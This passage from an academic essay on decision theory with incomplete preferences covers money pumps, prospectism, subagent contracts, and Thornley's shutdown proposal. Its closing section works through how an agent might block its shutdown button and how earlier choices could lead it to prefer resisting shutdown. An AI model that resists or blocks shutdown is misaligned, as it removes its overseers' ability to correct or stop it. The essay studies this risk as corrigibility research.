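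Their positive argument uses transitivity and the *Sure-Thing Principle*, which tells the agent to ignore any state in which two gambles have the same outcome. Let A be an apple, B an orange and C poison, which is worse than either fruit in every respect. Most people would accept that an agent should not care whether it gets the apple on heads and the poison on tails or the other way round. The same is true of the orange and the poison. Now consider four gambles over three equally likely states:

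| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G₁ | A | B | C |
| G₂ | C | B | A |
| G₃ | B | C | A |
| G₄ | B | A | C |

1. G₁ and G₂ differ only in which state gives the apple and which gives the poison, so the agent is indifferent between them.
2. G₂ and G₃ differ only in which state gives the orange and which gives the poison, so it is indifferent again.
3. G₃ and G₄ differ only by another swap of apple and poison. By transitivity, the agent is indifferent between G₁ and G₄.
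4. G₁ and G₄ both give poison in state 3. Ignoring that state, the agent must be indifferent between getting A in state 1 and B in state 2, and the reverse.

So although the agent has a preferential gap between A and B, it does not care which side of a fair coin gives which. In Hare's case, it can swap the contents of the box without the dollar, so that this box gives A on heads and B on tails. The box with the dollar is then better in both states.

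A defender of the rival view could reject the Sure-Thing Principle, which is closely related to Independence. But Lederman shows that the view also conflicts with ordinary judgements about gambles on a single good. In his example, Mira values marbles and matchsticks linearly, is neutral about risk, and has gaps between some bundles of the two. In one coin toss, she loses four matchsticks on heads and wins four on tails, so the toss is worth nothing on average. In another, she loses two marbles on heads and wins four on tails, so the toss is worth one marble on average. She should prefer the toss for marbles. Yet whether the coin lands heads or tails, she plausibly has no preference between what the two tosses give her, so the rival view permits her to choose the toss for matchsticks. Hare's most developed version of the rival view, which he rejects, would even let her turn down a coin toss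 in which she either wins a hundred matchsticks or loses one.

### Paying for the better prospects

*Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* nevertheless raises a new objection to prospectism. The agent can pay a small fee for the box with the dollar, or roll a die for free. One face gives it the box without the dollar, and the other five give it the box with the dollar. If the fee is ten cents, paying it leaves the agent with a holiday and 90 cents, while the die gives it a holiday and about 83 cents on average. Either way, each holiday has a probability of one half. Prospectism therefore requires an agent that values small sums linearly and is neutral about risk to pay.

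But rolling the die never gives the agent anything it likes less than what it would get by paying. On five faces, it gets the same holiday and ten cents more. On the remaining face, it gets the other holiday, which it can't compare with the holiday and 90 cents. *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* concludes that the agent should be allowed to roll, because the agent knows that the result will be no worse than paying and will probably be better.

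This is a harder case for prospectism than Hare's, since there is now a reason to choose the option it forbids. However, comparing the options state by state leaves out part of the cost. On the remaining face, rolling the die costs the agent 90 cents, but this doesn't affect the comparison because the holidays differ too. Prospectism counts the loss because it adds up the money separately from the holidays.

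Francis and Gustafsson also warn against *requiring* an agent to prefer any option that is never worse and sometimes better. Suppose three gambles yield (A+, B, A), (A, A+, B) and (B, A, A+) across three equally likely states. The agent would then have to prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* avoids this cycle by arguing only that an agent may choose such options.

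### What the agent may choose

A set of utility functions can also determine directly which options an agent may choose. In *Ensemble Prospectism*, Kaivanto (2016) defines prospectism as the rule that an option is permissible if, on at least one of the functions, no other option has higher utility. Kaivanto treats the options as certain, but the difference between this rule and Maximality is easiest to see with a lottery. Suppose the agent can take A, take B, or pay a fee worth 0.1 for an even chance of either. On the functions above, the lottery is worth v/2 − 0.1. It beats A only if v is above 0.2, and beats B only if v is below −0.2, so no function ranks it first and Kaivanto's definition rules it out. Maximality permits it, because the agent doesn't prefer A or B to it.

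In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley (not the Bradley who proposed Strong Maximality) wants to allow compromise options that no single completion ranks first. He also doubts whether Hare's theory applies to sequences of choices. In his main example, from Brian Hedden, the agent knows which of two boxes holds a safari and which holds a diving holiday. On Monday it puts $50 in one box, and on Tuesday it picks a box. If it picks the box without the money, it ends up worse off than if it had put the money in that box.

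In Hare's case, a preference between lotteries is enough to get the dollar. In Hedden's case, the agent has a preferential gap between the two boxes on Tuesday, and some completion ranks the box without the money first, so an agent that compares the boxes afresh may pick that one. Seamus Bradley's solution is to deny that an option is permissible just because the agent prefers nothing else to it. On his view, an agent that puts money in a box on Monday commits itself to picking that box on Tuesday. DSM gives the same result by comparing plans. An agent facing both chance events and later choices therefore needs a way to rank lotteries as well as a rule that takes earlier options into account.

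Kaivanto answers money pumps by treating the completions of the agent's preferences as votes. With A+, A and B, three strict rankings keep A+ above A. Two of them put A+ first and one puts B first, so the agent chooses A+. This protects the agent by closing its preferential gaps, so it wouldn't suit a designer who wants the agent to keep them. The resulting ranking is A+, then B, then A, which is also the bargain that Wentworth and Lorell's committee reaches. This ranking depends on which options are listed. B ranks above A here, but the same count puts B below A when the options are A, A− and B.

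### Must an agent prefer a mixture of A+ and B to A?

Thornley's defence of the Caprice Rule depends on a different comparison, between A and a lottery over A+ and B. An agent faces this lottery if it swaps A for B and may later be offered A+. A commenter argued that keeping A would be a mistake, because the lottery gives the agent either A+, which it prefers to A, or B, which it likes no less than A.

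Thornley denied that an agent must prefer the lottery, and gave an example. Let A be a career as an accountant, A+ the same career with an extra dollar of salary, and B a career as a musician. Someone might reasonably have no preference between A and a lottery that almost always gives B and occasionally gives A+. A tiny chance of an extra dollar in accounting shouldn't settle the choice between accounting and music.

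He made this precise by giving each career a score for love and a score for money: (0, 10) for A, (0, 11) for A+ and (10, 0) for B. One utility function weights love at 0.6 and money at 0.4, and another reverses the weights. Consider a lottery that gives A+ with probability 0.1 and B otherwise. Its average scores are 9 for love and 1.1 for money. (Thornley wrote 0.11 for money, but the slip doesn't affect his conclusion.)

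| Weights | Utility of the lottery | Utility of A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Love 0.6, money 0.4 | 5.84 | 4 |
| Love 0.4, money 0.6 | 4.26 | 6 |

The functions disagree, so the agent has a gap until the probability of A+ reaches about 77%. Above that, both functions rank the lottery higher.

Thornley also argued that the commenter's principle leads to cyclic preferences. Take two states and four options:

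| Option | State 1 | State 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B for certain | B | B |
| First lottery | B− | A+ |
| A for certain | A | A |
| Second lottery | A− | B+ |

The principle requires the agent to prefer each option to the one below it, and to prefer the second lottery to getting B for certain. In each of these comparisons, one option is better in one state and the agent has a preferential gap in the other state. The table uses the same two states throughout, though the commenter suspected that Thornley had matched them up differently for each comparison.

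The commenter also objected that any agent with limited precision has small gaps like the one between the careers, and that a more precise version of the agent would do better by its own standards. Thornley answered that some agents have gaps because they haven't worked out the right completion, while others have no right completion to find. For the second kind, greater precision would not reveal a ranking.

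Independence supports Thornley's position. It implies that changing A to A+ in part of a lottery is an improvement, but replacing A with B in the rest gives a lottery that is separated from the improved one by a gap. These two steps don't establish a preference for the final lottery over A. Representing the agent's preferences with a set of utility functions gives a stronger result. If the agent has a gap between A and B, some function ranks A above B and another ranks B above A. When the chance of A+ is small enough, the first function also ranks A above the lottery between A+ and B, while the second ranks the lottery above A. The agent must then have a gap between A and the lottery.

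But the same axiom requires the agent to prefer ½A+ + ½B to ½A + ½B, because B appears equally on both sides and cancels. In Thornley's comparison, B appears on only one side, so the disagreement about B matters. An agent can therefore have all the gaps that Thornley describes and still have to take the dollar in Hare's case.

### What it costs to reject these principles

When a coin decides which of two choices an agent will face, each of its plans leads to a lottery. The argument that such plans partly complete the agent's preferences assumes that the agent judges whole plans by their lotteries and prefers a lottery that replaces A with A+ and leaves the chance of B unchanged. An agent could avoid the conclusion by judging each choice separately after the toss, but judging choices separately also exposes it to the single-souring pump.

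Rejecting Independence has some appeal, because the axiom conflicts with Lederman's principle of *Negative Dominance*. Under this principle, an agent that prefers one lottery to another must prefer some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. Mira, for example, has no preference between keeping what she owns and making a trade in which she gains four of either item and loses two of the other. A coin toss between the two possible trades gains her one of each item on average. Given her linear values and risk neutrality, Independence requires her to prefer the toss to keeping what she owns, even though she prefers neither of its outcomes to what she owns.

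Francis and Gustafsson accept preferences of this kind. Someone might prefer a job with a $160,000 salary and 35 days of holiday to an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The certain job offers more salary and more holiday than the lottery does on average, even if the person can't compare it with either of the other jobs. Keeping Negative Dominance has drawbacks too. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) show in *Share the Sugar* that, given gaps and some plausible assumptions, it conflicts with the weak principle that a lottery is better if it gives some people clearly better prospects and everyone else equally good ones.

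However, giving up Independence is not enough to block the argument about plans. Lederman constructs a theory that drops Independence but satisfies both Negative Dominance and Stochastic Dominance. If the coin is fair, Stochastic Dominance alone implies a preference for ½A+ + ½B over ½A + ½B. If the coin is biased, the two lotteries may have different chances of B, and Stochastic Dominance may not rank them. The result then depends on how much the utility functions differ on the value of B.

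To block the fair-coin argument, a critic has to reject Stochastic Dominance. By Francis and Gustafsson's reasoning, the critic must then give up transitivity, the Sure-Thing Principle, or the judgement that it doesn't matter which side of a coin brings the apple and which brings the poison. Thornley would find this especially hard, because his defence of resolute choice relies partly on his agents satisfying every standard axiom except completeness, including Independence.

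## How chance ties together choices in different branches

An agent that prefers ½A+ + ½B to ½A + ½B can gain by coordinating two choices even if it will face only one of them. Wentworth and Lorell base their case for complete preferences on such gains. Their committee can bargain over a known series of offers, but the offers in *Why Not Subagents?* are random, so the bargain has to cover offers that may never come.

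### The pizza contract

The committee has two members, John and David, who must share a pizza. Each has complete preferences over five toppings:

| Pizza | John's utility | David's utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Both rank pepperoni above mushroom, but John ranks anchovy below both and David ranks it above both. The committee therefore prefers pepperoni to mushroom and has a gap between anchovy and each of them. Mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy correspond to A, A+ and B. John and David receive a few offers, each to swap whatever pizza they hold for a random one, and either of them can veto a swap. The argument then runs as follows:

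1. Without an agreement, John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni.
2. Before any offers arrive, each promises to give up his veto. The committee now ranks sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.
3. This agreement may be bad for one of them. If pepperoni offers are much more common than anchovy offers, David gives up more anchovy than he gains.
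4. They therefore randomise. As soon as they sign, a random draw puts John's promise into force with probability p and David's with probability q. Raising p makes anchovy more likely, and raising q makes it less likely.
5. If two certain promises would make anchovy more likely than before, they keep q at 1 and lower p until its probability is back where it started. If two certain promises would make anchovy less likely, they keep p at 1 and lower q.
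6. The chance of anchovy is now unchanged, and some of the chance of mushroom has become a chance of pepperoni, which both prefer.

A single offer can produce the gain. Suppose John and David are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy, and then get one offer, which is anchovy with probability ¼ and pepperoni with probability ¾.

| Agreement | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | John's expected utility | David's expected utility |
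| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1.875 | 2.375 |
| Both promises certain | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| John's promise certain, David's with probability 1/3 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 | 2.5 |

John gives way if they hold mushroom and are offered anchovy, and David sometimes gives way if they hold anchovy and are offered pepperoni. They get only one offer, so only one of these cases can occur, and they never swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni. Both members gain from this randomised agreement, but David would refuse to make both promises certain.

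### From one contract to a complete ranking

Wentworth and Lorell call preferences *strongly incomplete* if the system prefers one outcome to another and has no preference between either of them and some third outcome. If preferences are transitive, this pattern reveals a preferential gap. Wherever it occurs, the system can make a randomised commitment that shifts some probability from a worse outcome to a better one, so it has a reason to keep making such commitments until the pattern is gone.

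Wentworth and Lorell then show that a utility function can represent the remaining preferences. They start with each outcome in its own set and merge any two sets with no preferences between their members, repeating this until no more sets can merge. After that, if one outcome in a set ranks above one outcome in another set, every outcome in the first must rank above every outcome in the second, because otherwise the pattern would still be there. Numbering the sets in order gives the utility function. In the single-offer case above, David's promise fails to take effect two times out of three. The committee then has no preference between anchovy and pepperoni but ranks both above mushroom, so they can treat anchovy and pepperoni as tied.

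They conclude that a system with strongly incomplete preferences has an incentive to complete them, and that a system with no such gains left is a utility maximiser, unless bargaining breaks down. The argument assumes a finite number of outcomes and members who agree on how likely each offer is. Both linked swaps must also have some chance of being offered, because a promise about a swap that can never happen benefits nobody. One commenter pointed out that some decisions, such as who survives an accident, are irreversible.

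The argument also assumes that John and David compare only the two pizzas when an offer arrives, but consider future offers when they sign the contract. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this and suggest that it fits systems whose preferences a designer, evolution or training has shaped in advance. For other systems, they would replace the utility of each pizza with a value that includes what it might later be swapped for. Those values change as time runs out and information comes in, so John and David would have to commit to a policy instead of a fixed ranking.

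### One coin toss and two choices

The argument works without the committee or the vetoes. The following example, which does not come from Wentworth and Lorell or their critics, uses only one toss of a fair coin. The agent chooses between A and B if the coin lands heads, and between A+ and B if it lands tails. As in the earlier calculations, every utility function gives u(A) = 0 and u(A+) = 1, while v = u(B) varies from −1 to 2. Each plan lists the choice on heads first.

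| Plan | Lottery | Expected utility | Best when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (A, A+) | ½A + ½A+ | ½ | v ≤ 0 |
| (A, B) | ½A + ½B | v/2 | Never |
| (B, A+) | ½A+ + ½B | (v + 1)/2 | 0 ≤ v ≤ 1 |
| (B, B) | B for certain | v | v ≥ 1 |

The plan (B, A+) is worth ½ more than (A, B) whatever v is, because both give B half the time, and the rest of the time (B, A+) gives A+ while (A, B) gives A. An agent that judges plans by their lotteries therefore rules out (A, B). Each of the other three plans is best for one range of v, and these ranges correspond to ranking B below A, between A and A+, or above A+ in a complete ranking.

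The agent may still take either option on heads and either option on tails. But if it would take A on heads, it must take A+ rather than B on tails. In the example with concert tickets and meals, one pick limited the other because the agent kept both items. Here it makes only one of the two choices and gets only one item.

Remembering declined options is not enough to enforce this constraint, because when the coin lands, the agent has not declined anything and has a gap between its two available options. Checking whether an option belongs to some acceptable plan doesn't help either, because all the options on heads and tails do. Suppose the agent adopts (B, B) but lets itself switch to another acceptable plan at any time. On heads, it might switch to (A, A+) and take A. On tails, it might stay with (B, B) and take B. An agent disposed to act this way faces the lottery ½A + ½B, as if it had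 adopted (A, B).

So being free to switch between permissible plans is harmless when outcomes are certain, but can harm the agent when there are chance events. Here the agent has to settle on one plan before the coin toss and keep to it, as an agent following Gustafsson's Conservative Approach would. Keeping to the plan never requires it to act against a preference, since it has a preferential gap between its two options however the coin lands.

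The constraint becomes tighter as the number of branches grows. Suppose chance picks one of ten choices with equal probability. In each, the agent can take B or an A option, and the ten A options are worth 1, 2, 3, ..., 10. The agent has a gap between B and every one of them. If it considered each choice separately, it could combine its answers in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. But a plan that takes one A option and refuses a better one is worse than an otherwise identical plan that swaps those two choices. This leaves only the eleven plans that take every A option above some cut-off and B everywhere else, including the plans that always take B and always take the A option.

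### The cost of tossing a coin at each gap

Thornley often treats random choice between two options as the mark of a missing preference. Suppose the agent in the coin example tosses a second coin, also fair, to settle whichever gap it faces. On heads, it gets an even chance of A or B, worth v/2. On tails, it gets an even chance of A+ or B, worth (1 + v)/2. Before the first toss, this policy is worth

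½ · v/2 + ½ · (1 + v)/2 = ¼ + v/2.

Tossing a coin at each gap gives A and A+ a quarter of the time each and B half the time. Choosing (B, A+) also gives B half the time, but gives A+ the other half. It is therefore worth ½ + v/2, which is ¼ more than tossing a coin at each gap, for every v.

Choosing a whole plan at random does not necessarily help. If an agent chooses between (A, A+) and (B, B) by tossing a coin before it starts, it faces the same lottery of ¼A + ¼A+ + ½B. Both plans are permissible, but this lottery is worse than (B, A+). Picking each of the three permissible plans with probability one third is also worse than always following (B, A+). The agent can mix (B, A+) with either (A, A+) or (B, B) without this loss, which arises whenever (A, A+) and (B, B) both have some chance of being picked.

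Under the Caprice Rule, the agent chooses "arbitrarily/stochastically" among the sequences the rule permits, so it matters whether a random choice between plans counts as a plan. If it does, the rule forbids the mixture of (A, A+) and (B, B), and the agent has to choose among plans in some other way. If random choice is only a tiebreaker applied after the rule, each plan the agent carries out is permissible, but someone who runs the agent many times gets worse results than they could have.

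A similar problem arises in sequences of trades. Danan (2010), in *Randomization vs. Selection*, shows that an agent that systematically randomises between options it cannot compare may fall into a money pump, and that it can avoid the losses by deliberately selecting one of them. Randomising between options causes no loss if the agent is indifferent between them. Likewise, in the coin example, an agent indifferent between A and B could choose between them at random on heads without loss, but it would always take A+ on tails.

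A tiebreaker that keeps whatever the agent already has can also lead to a loss. Suppose that on heads the agent holds A and can swap it for B, and that on tails it holds B and can swap it for A+. If it settles each gap by refusing to swap, it follows (A, B). The pizza committee does this before it signs a contract. The agent avoids the loss only if it rules out (A, B) before applying the tiebreaker.

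### Undominated plans and weighted utilities

In the coin example, every surviving plan is best on some utility function, but if the coin is biased, a plan can survive without being best on any. Suppose the coin lands heads 10% of the time, so (A, B) is worth 0.9v.

| Plan | Expected utility | If v = −1 | If v = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (A, A+) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| (A, B) | 0.9v | −0.9 | 1.8 |
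| (B, A+) | 0.9 + 0.1v | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| (B, B) | v | −1 | 2 |

No other plan beats (A, B) on every function. The first and third plans do worse when v is 2, and (B, B) does worse when v is −1. Maximality therefore permits (A, B). But (A, B) is not the best plan for any value of v, since (A, A+) beats it whenever v is zero or less, and (B, B) beats it whenever v is above zero.

Randomising removes the discrepancy. Before the toss, the agent can pick (B, B) with probability 8/9 and (B, A+) with probability 1/9. This gives B 90% of the time and A+ 10% of the time. (A, B) also gives B 90% of the time, but it gives A instead of A+ the other 10%, so the random plan is better by 0.1 on every function. John and David do the same, adjusting probabilities until the chance of the incomparable outcome is unchanged and the only difference is an improvement.

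The general result comes from welfare economics, where the utility functions belong to different people. An outcome is *Pareto optimal* if nobody can gain without someone else losing. *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) summarises what economists know about finding such outcomes by maximising a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. For an agent with gaps in its preferences, each person can stand for one of the agent's utility functions. A plan is then Pareto optimal if no other plan does at least as well on every function and better on at least one.

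We can find the weights by plotting each plan in the fair-coin example as a point, with its expected utility when v = −1 on one axis and when v = 2 on the other. (A, A+) is at (½, ½), (B, A+) is at (0, 1½) and (B, B) is at (−1, 2). An agent that can randomise can also reach every point on the lines between plans and in the area they enclose. This shape has no dents, so through any point on its upper-right edge we can draw a straight line that leaves the whole shape on one side. The slope of the line gives the weights. For (B, A+), the function with v = 2 can have any weight from ⅓ to ⅔, and the other function has the rest. Averaging the two functions with these weights gives a single function with v between 0 and 1, which is the range in which (B, A+) is best.

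The result holds under three conditions:

- The agent compares lotteries by their expected utility on each function in a set, which implies Independence.
- The agent can choose between plans at random, so that the set of achievable utilities is convex, meaning that it has no dents.
- There are finitely many plans and functions. Otherwise, some of the weights may have to be zero.

Zero weights matter because they can make a weighted sum lose some of the agent's strict preferences, in which case it isn't a completion. If the pizza committee's sum gave David's utilities no weight, it would rank two plans equally when they were equally good for John, even if the committee strictly preferred one because it was better for David. With finitely many plans and functions, the achievable utilities form a shape with flat sides, and Che and colleagues prove that every Pareto optimal point of such a shape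 maximises a sum in which all the weights are positive. For other closed convex sets, they use a sequence of weighted sums. The agent maximises the first, breaks ties with the second, and continues until it reaches a sum in which every weight is positive.

The second condition also explains why Maximality sometimes disagrees with Kaivanto's version of prospectism, which requires an option to be best on at least one utility function. Decision theorists who work with sets of probability distributions, instead of sets of utility functions, call the analogue of Kaivanto's rule *E-admissibility*. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) notes that E-admissibility and maximality always agree when there are two options, and agree on larger sets of options if the decision maker can randomise.

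The pizza contract is an example of the general result. If John's utilities have a weight of ⅓ and David's ⅔, anchovy and pepperoni are each worth 2⅓ and mushroom is worth 1⅓. To maximise the weighted sum, the committee should always switch from mushroom to anchovy, but it can switch from anchovy to pepperoni as often or as rarely as it likes. Under the randomised agreement in the single-offer case, John's promise is always in force and David's is in force a third of the time, so the agreement maximises this sum.

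### How much of a completion is this?

Before the toss, the agent's preferences do not favour any completion. It may follow a plan that fits an agent who ranks B below A, between A and A+, or above A+. Petersen and Chen would say that nothing has been trammelled, because (A, B) was never permissible and the other three plans remain open until the agent picks one. But whichever plan it picks, its choices on heads and on tails fit a single complete ranking.

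The same holds for a much larger class of decisions than known sequences. An agent's choices in two branches of a plan can't reveal a preference gap, just as two picks can't when the agent foresees both and keeps what it picks. This further weakens Petersen's menu test, in which taking B from {A, A+, B} and A+ from {A+, B, B+} reveals a gap. If the agent knows that a fair coin will decide which menu it gets, this combination leads to ½B + ½A+. Taking A+ from the first menu and B+ from the second leads to ½A+ + ½B+, which is better. An agent that plans for both menus will therefore never follow the combination that would reveal its gap.

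Wentworth accurately describes what DSM does within a single run for such an agent. The plan the agent picks at the start can cover every choice to which it assigns some probability, including choices it will almost certainly never face.

The completion is still partial. As with known sequences, the agent may act on a different ranking after a reset, and its plan does not cover options it has not thought of. A plan also usually fits more than one ranking. Someone who knows the agent is following (B, A+) can infer only that v is somewhere from 0 to 1.

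This last kind of openness shrinks as the agent plans for more possibilities. In the example with ten branches, a plan that takes the A options worth 7 or more, and B otherwise, implies that B is worth between 6 and 7. With a thousand A options spread evenly over the same range, a plan would narrow B's value to within about a hundredth. An agent that plans in detail for an environment with many possibilities may therefore act on a nearly exact exchange rate between A options and B, although its preferences don't support that rate over many others.

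### Does planning ahead answer the argument?

Thornley's main reply is that an agent that plans ahead gains nothing from the contract. In his comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, he points out that the Caprice Rule already moves probability from the worse outcome to the better one. He thinks that an agent with a model of future trades can handle uncertain offers in decision trees of any complexity by predicting its later choices and treating each present option as a lottery. Such an agent will not choose a lottery if it knows that a better one is available, and if it does not know, it sees no reason to change its preferences.

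This shows that an agent can get the gain without filling its gaps in advance. In the coin example, it can do so by adopting any of the three permissible plans. However, the plan then ties its choices together much as a contract would, so the reply does not show that the agent will behave differently from one with complete preferences. How the agent predicts its later choices also matters. If it correctly predicts that it will toss a coin at each gap, it still faces a lottery worse than (B, A+). In this example there is no earlier choice at which the prediction could help, so the agent has to decide both choices together.

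Thornley's answer about ignorance does not cover a designer who knows what the agent cannot. He accepts Wentworth and Lorell's result about far-sighted designers who set the preferences of short-sighted agents, but denies that it makes complete preferences inevitable, since a designer can choose to leave them incomplete. However, training may shape preferences as such a designer would, without anyone intending it. A process that rewards average results over many episodes would favour (B, A+) over coin tosses if it gave A+ a higher reward than A.

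Thornley also doubts that filling gaps always helps a short-sighted agent. In his example, the agent is equally likely to face either of two pumps, and both begin with a choice between A and B. In one pump, choosing B leads to a chance to swap it for A+. In the other, choosing A leads to a chance to swap it for B+. The agent misses the better version of what it chose if it takes A in the first pump or B in the second. If it takes A with probability p, this happens with probability

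½p + ½(1 − p) = ½,

so committing it to A or to B makes no difference.

The calculation is right, but it covers only commitments about the first choice. If the agent tosses a fair coin at every gap, it ends with A and B three-eighths of the time each, and with A+ and B+ an eighth of the time each. If the designer commits it to accept A+ or B+ whenever it gets the chance, it ends with each of the four outcomes a quarter of the time. This moves an eighth of the probability from A to A+ and another eighth from B to B+. The commitment ranks A+ above B and B+ above A, and removes every instance of strong incompleteness. Thornley's example therefore supports Wentworth and Lorell's claim that some commitment will help, although it also shows that the commitment need not settle the choice between A and B.

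Wentworth suspected that examples like Thornley's work only because most trades have no chance of happening in small trees. Petersen replied that tree size does not affect his theorems. This is also true for trees with chance events, but it concerns only whether the agent can avoid dominated plans. Tree size greatly affects how many combinations of choices are dominated, as the case with ten branches illustrates.

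Wentworth's point about probability bears on how strong the incentive is. In the coin example, if heads has probability h, an agent following (A, B) can move probability from A to A+ without changing the chance of B, but only up to the smaller of h and 1 − h. This limit is a half for a fair coin and a thousandth for a coin that lands heads once in a thousand tosses. A rare branch still constrains an agent that plans perfectly, but it may make no practical difference for an agent with limited foresight or a training process that only samples some situations.

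### Can anyone observe the constraint?

The coin lands only one way, so an observer of a single run sees only one choice. If the agent takes A on heads, it may be following (A, A+) or the forbidden (A, B). If it takes B on tails, it may be following (B, B) or (A, B). The observer therefore can't tell from a single run whether the agent's plan was permissible.

Repeating the experiment with fresh copies may not reveal which plans they follow. Suppose half the copies follow (A, A+) and half follow (B, B). Then half of those that see heads take A, and half of those that see tails take B. The frequencies would be the same if every copy tossed a coin to choose at its gap, or if half the copies followed (A, B) and half followed (B, A+). More generally, *Identification of Incomplete Preferences* (2021) explains that dropping completeness weakens the link between choice data and preferences, because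 an observed choice is then only one selection from a set of undominated options.

Some frequencies would still reveal a violation. A copy that follows a permissible plan and takes A on heads would have taken A+ on tails. So if every copy follows such a plan and the coin is independent of the plan, the proportion taking A on heads cannot exceed the proportion taking A+ on tails, apart from sampling error. If 70% take A on heads but only 40% take A+ on tails, at least 30% must be following (A, B). However, frequencies within this limit don't show that every copy is following a permissible plan. If 40% take A on heads and 70% take A+ on tails, the copies could all be on permissible plans, with 40% following (A, A+), 30% (B, A+) and 30% (B, B). But the same figures could come from copies that settle each choice separately.

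A developer who can save and copy an AI system has a better test. The developer can copy the system after it has settled on a plan but before the toss, then run one copy on heads and another on tails. In his exchange with Petersen, Wentworth noted that interventions of this kind open up extra ways to reveal preferences. If the copies chose A on heads and B on tails, this would show that the agent had not coordinated its choices, provided that neither copy chose by a new random draw after the toss. If the copies followed (B, A+), their choices would be consistent with the constraint, but the developer could not tell from this pair alone whether the agent had complete preferences or had incomplete preferences and a settled plan. To find out, the developer would have to rerun the agent several times from a point before it adopted its plan and see whether it ever settled on a plan that fits a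 different ranking.

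## Can earlier choices give the agent a reason to resist shutdown?

An agent that plans in detail may act as if it had filled many of the gaps in its preferences. This threatens Thornley's proposal only if it leads the agent to interfere with its shutdown button. For example, an agent whose earlier choices committed it to favouring longer trajectories could gain by delaying shutdown. In an exchange with Wentworth, Thornley argued that trammelling will not have this effect, because his agents would also prefer not to resist shutdown and trammelling cannot remove that preference.

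### Why gaps are not enough

Under the proposal, the agent has a preferential gap between any two trajectories of different lengths, however much better one of them becomes. Thornley reasons that such an agent won't give up anything to make one length more likely than another, and so won't give up anything to prevent or cause shutdown.

But a gap permits either option. If the agent saw allowing shutdown as choosing a short trajectory and resisting as choosing a long one, and it settled gaps at random, it would sometimes resist. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, answers that a competent agent will see itself as choosing between lotteries. Resistance can fail, and people may let the agent run even if it doesn't resist, so every trajectory length has some probability whatever the agent does.

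Gaps between trajectories do not determine how the agent ranks those lotteries. In Thornley's example, the agent can leave the button alone or block it. He writes (1, 2, shutdown) for a trajectory in which the agent gets utility 1 at the first timestep and 2 at the second, and shuts down at the third.

| Action | Trajectory | Probability | Total utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave | (1, shutdown) | 0.9 | 1 |
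| Leave | (1, 2, shutdown) | 0.1 | 3 |
| Block | (0, shutdown) | 0.1 | 0 |
| Block | (0, 2, shutdown) | 0.9 | 2 |

Blocking the button lowers the agent's utility by 1 at the first timestep but raises the probability of the longer trajectory from 0.1 to 0.9. An agent that maximises expected total utility would block, because Leave is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 and Block is worth 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

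Now suppose the agent has gaps, and a set of utility functions represents its preferences. Each function adds a bonus c to the total utility of the longer trajectories, and c takes every real value across the set. For any pairing of a short trajectory with a long one, some functions then rank the short one higher and others the long one, as the proposal requires. Leave is worth 1.2 + 0.1c and Block is worth 1.8 + 0.9c, so Block is worth more when c is above −0.75 and Leave is worth more when c is below it. The agent therefore has a gap between Leave and Block too, and may choose either.

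### Timestep Dominance

Thornley's second requirement, Timestep Dominance, is meant to supply the missing preference for Leave over Block. The agent compares the two actions separately for each possible shutdown time, ignoring how likely each time is. If it shuts down at the second timestep, Leave gives it 1 and Block gives it 0. If it shuts down at the third, Leave gives it 3 and Block gives it 2. Leave is better in both cases, so it timestep-dominates Block and the agent must prefer it. Both actions must give positive probability to the same shutdown times, since otherwise the agent would have to condition on an impossible event.

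In his later paper, Thornley calls a similar condition Neutrality and derives it from gaps together with a principle about paying. He imagines a customer at an ice cream shop who has no preference between the flavours on a prize wheel. For a dollar, the server will bias the wheel towards a flavour the customer chooses. Thornley thinks the customer will refuse, whether the lack of preference comes from indifference or from gaps. Similarly, an agent with no preference between trajectory lengths should refuse to pay to change their probabilities.

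The principle is easy to accept for indifference, where it follows from Independence, but it is a stronger claim about gaps. If one of the customer's utility functions ranks pistachio far above the other flavours, the bribe is worth a dollar on that function, so the customer has a gap between paying and refusing. Thornley replies that it would be strange for a customer who spins the wheel when they could simply pick a flavour to pay to bias it when they can't pick. He also expects training to discourage such payments. If a coffee-fetching robot doesn't care which of two identical cups it gets, its owner won't want it to bribe the barista for the left one.

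Timestep Dominance therefore requires something that the usual representation of gaps does not provide. Thornley accepts in a footnote that agents satisfying his later version of it violate Independence. His original defence of resolute choice relied partly on his agents satisfying every axiom except completeness, but he drops that reason in his later defence.

Timestep Dominance leaves many choices open. One commenter worried that it would stop an agent from ever giving up utility now for more later, because shutdown might come before the later gain. Thornley answered that neither option dominates in such a case, since the sacrifice leaves the agent worse off if shutdown comes early and better off if it comes late. The agent may therefore choose either. It would be of little use without this freedom, but Timestep Dominance also does not rule out any act of resistance that makes the agent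 better off given shutdown at some particular time.

### Why trammelling might leave the preference intact

Thornley's main reply to Wentworth is that trammelling turns gaps into preferences but does not overturn existing preferences. The agent already prefers Leave to Block, so there is no gap between them for trammelling to fill.

DSM supports him on this, because it forbids the agent from choosing an option when the agent prefers another that is still available. As long as Leave is available, nothing the agent declined earlier can make Block permissible.

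A preference for Block might still arise indirectly. The agent has a gap between (1, shutdown) and (0, 2, shutdown), which are the most likely results of Leave and Block respectively. Earlier choices might lead it to favour (0, 2, shutdown), and it might then carry this preference over to the two lotteries. On the utility functions above, (0, 2, shutdown) ranks higher when c is above −1, and Block ranks higher when c is above −0.75. An agent that compares lotteries by expected utility would therefore prefer Block if its earlier choices led it to favour (0, 2, shutdown) strongly enough.

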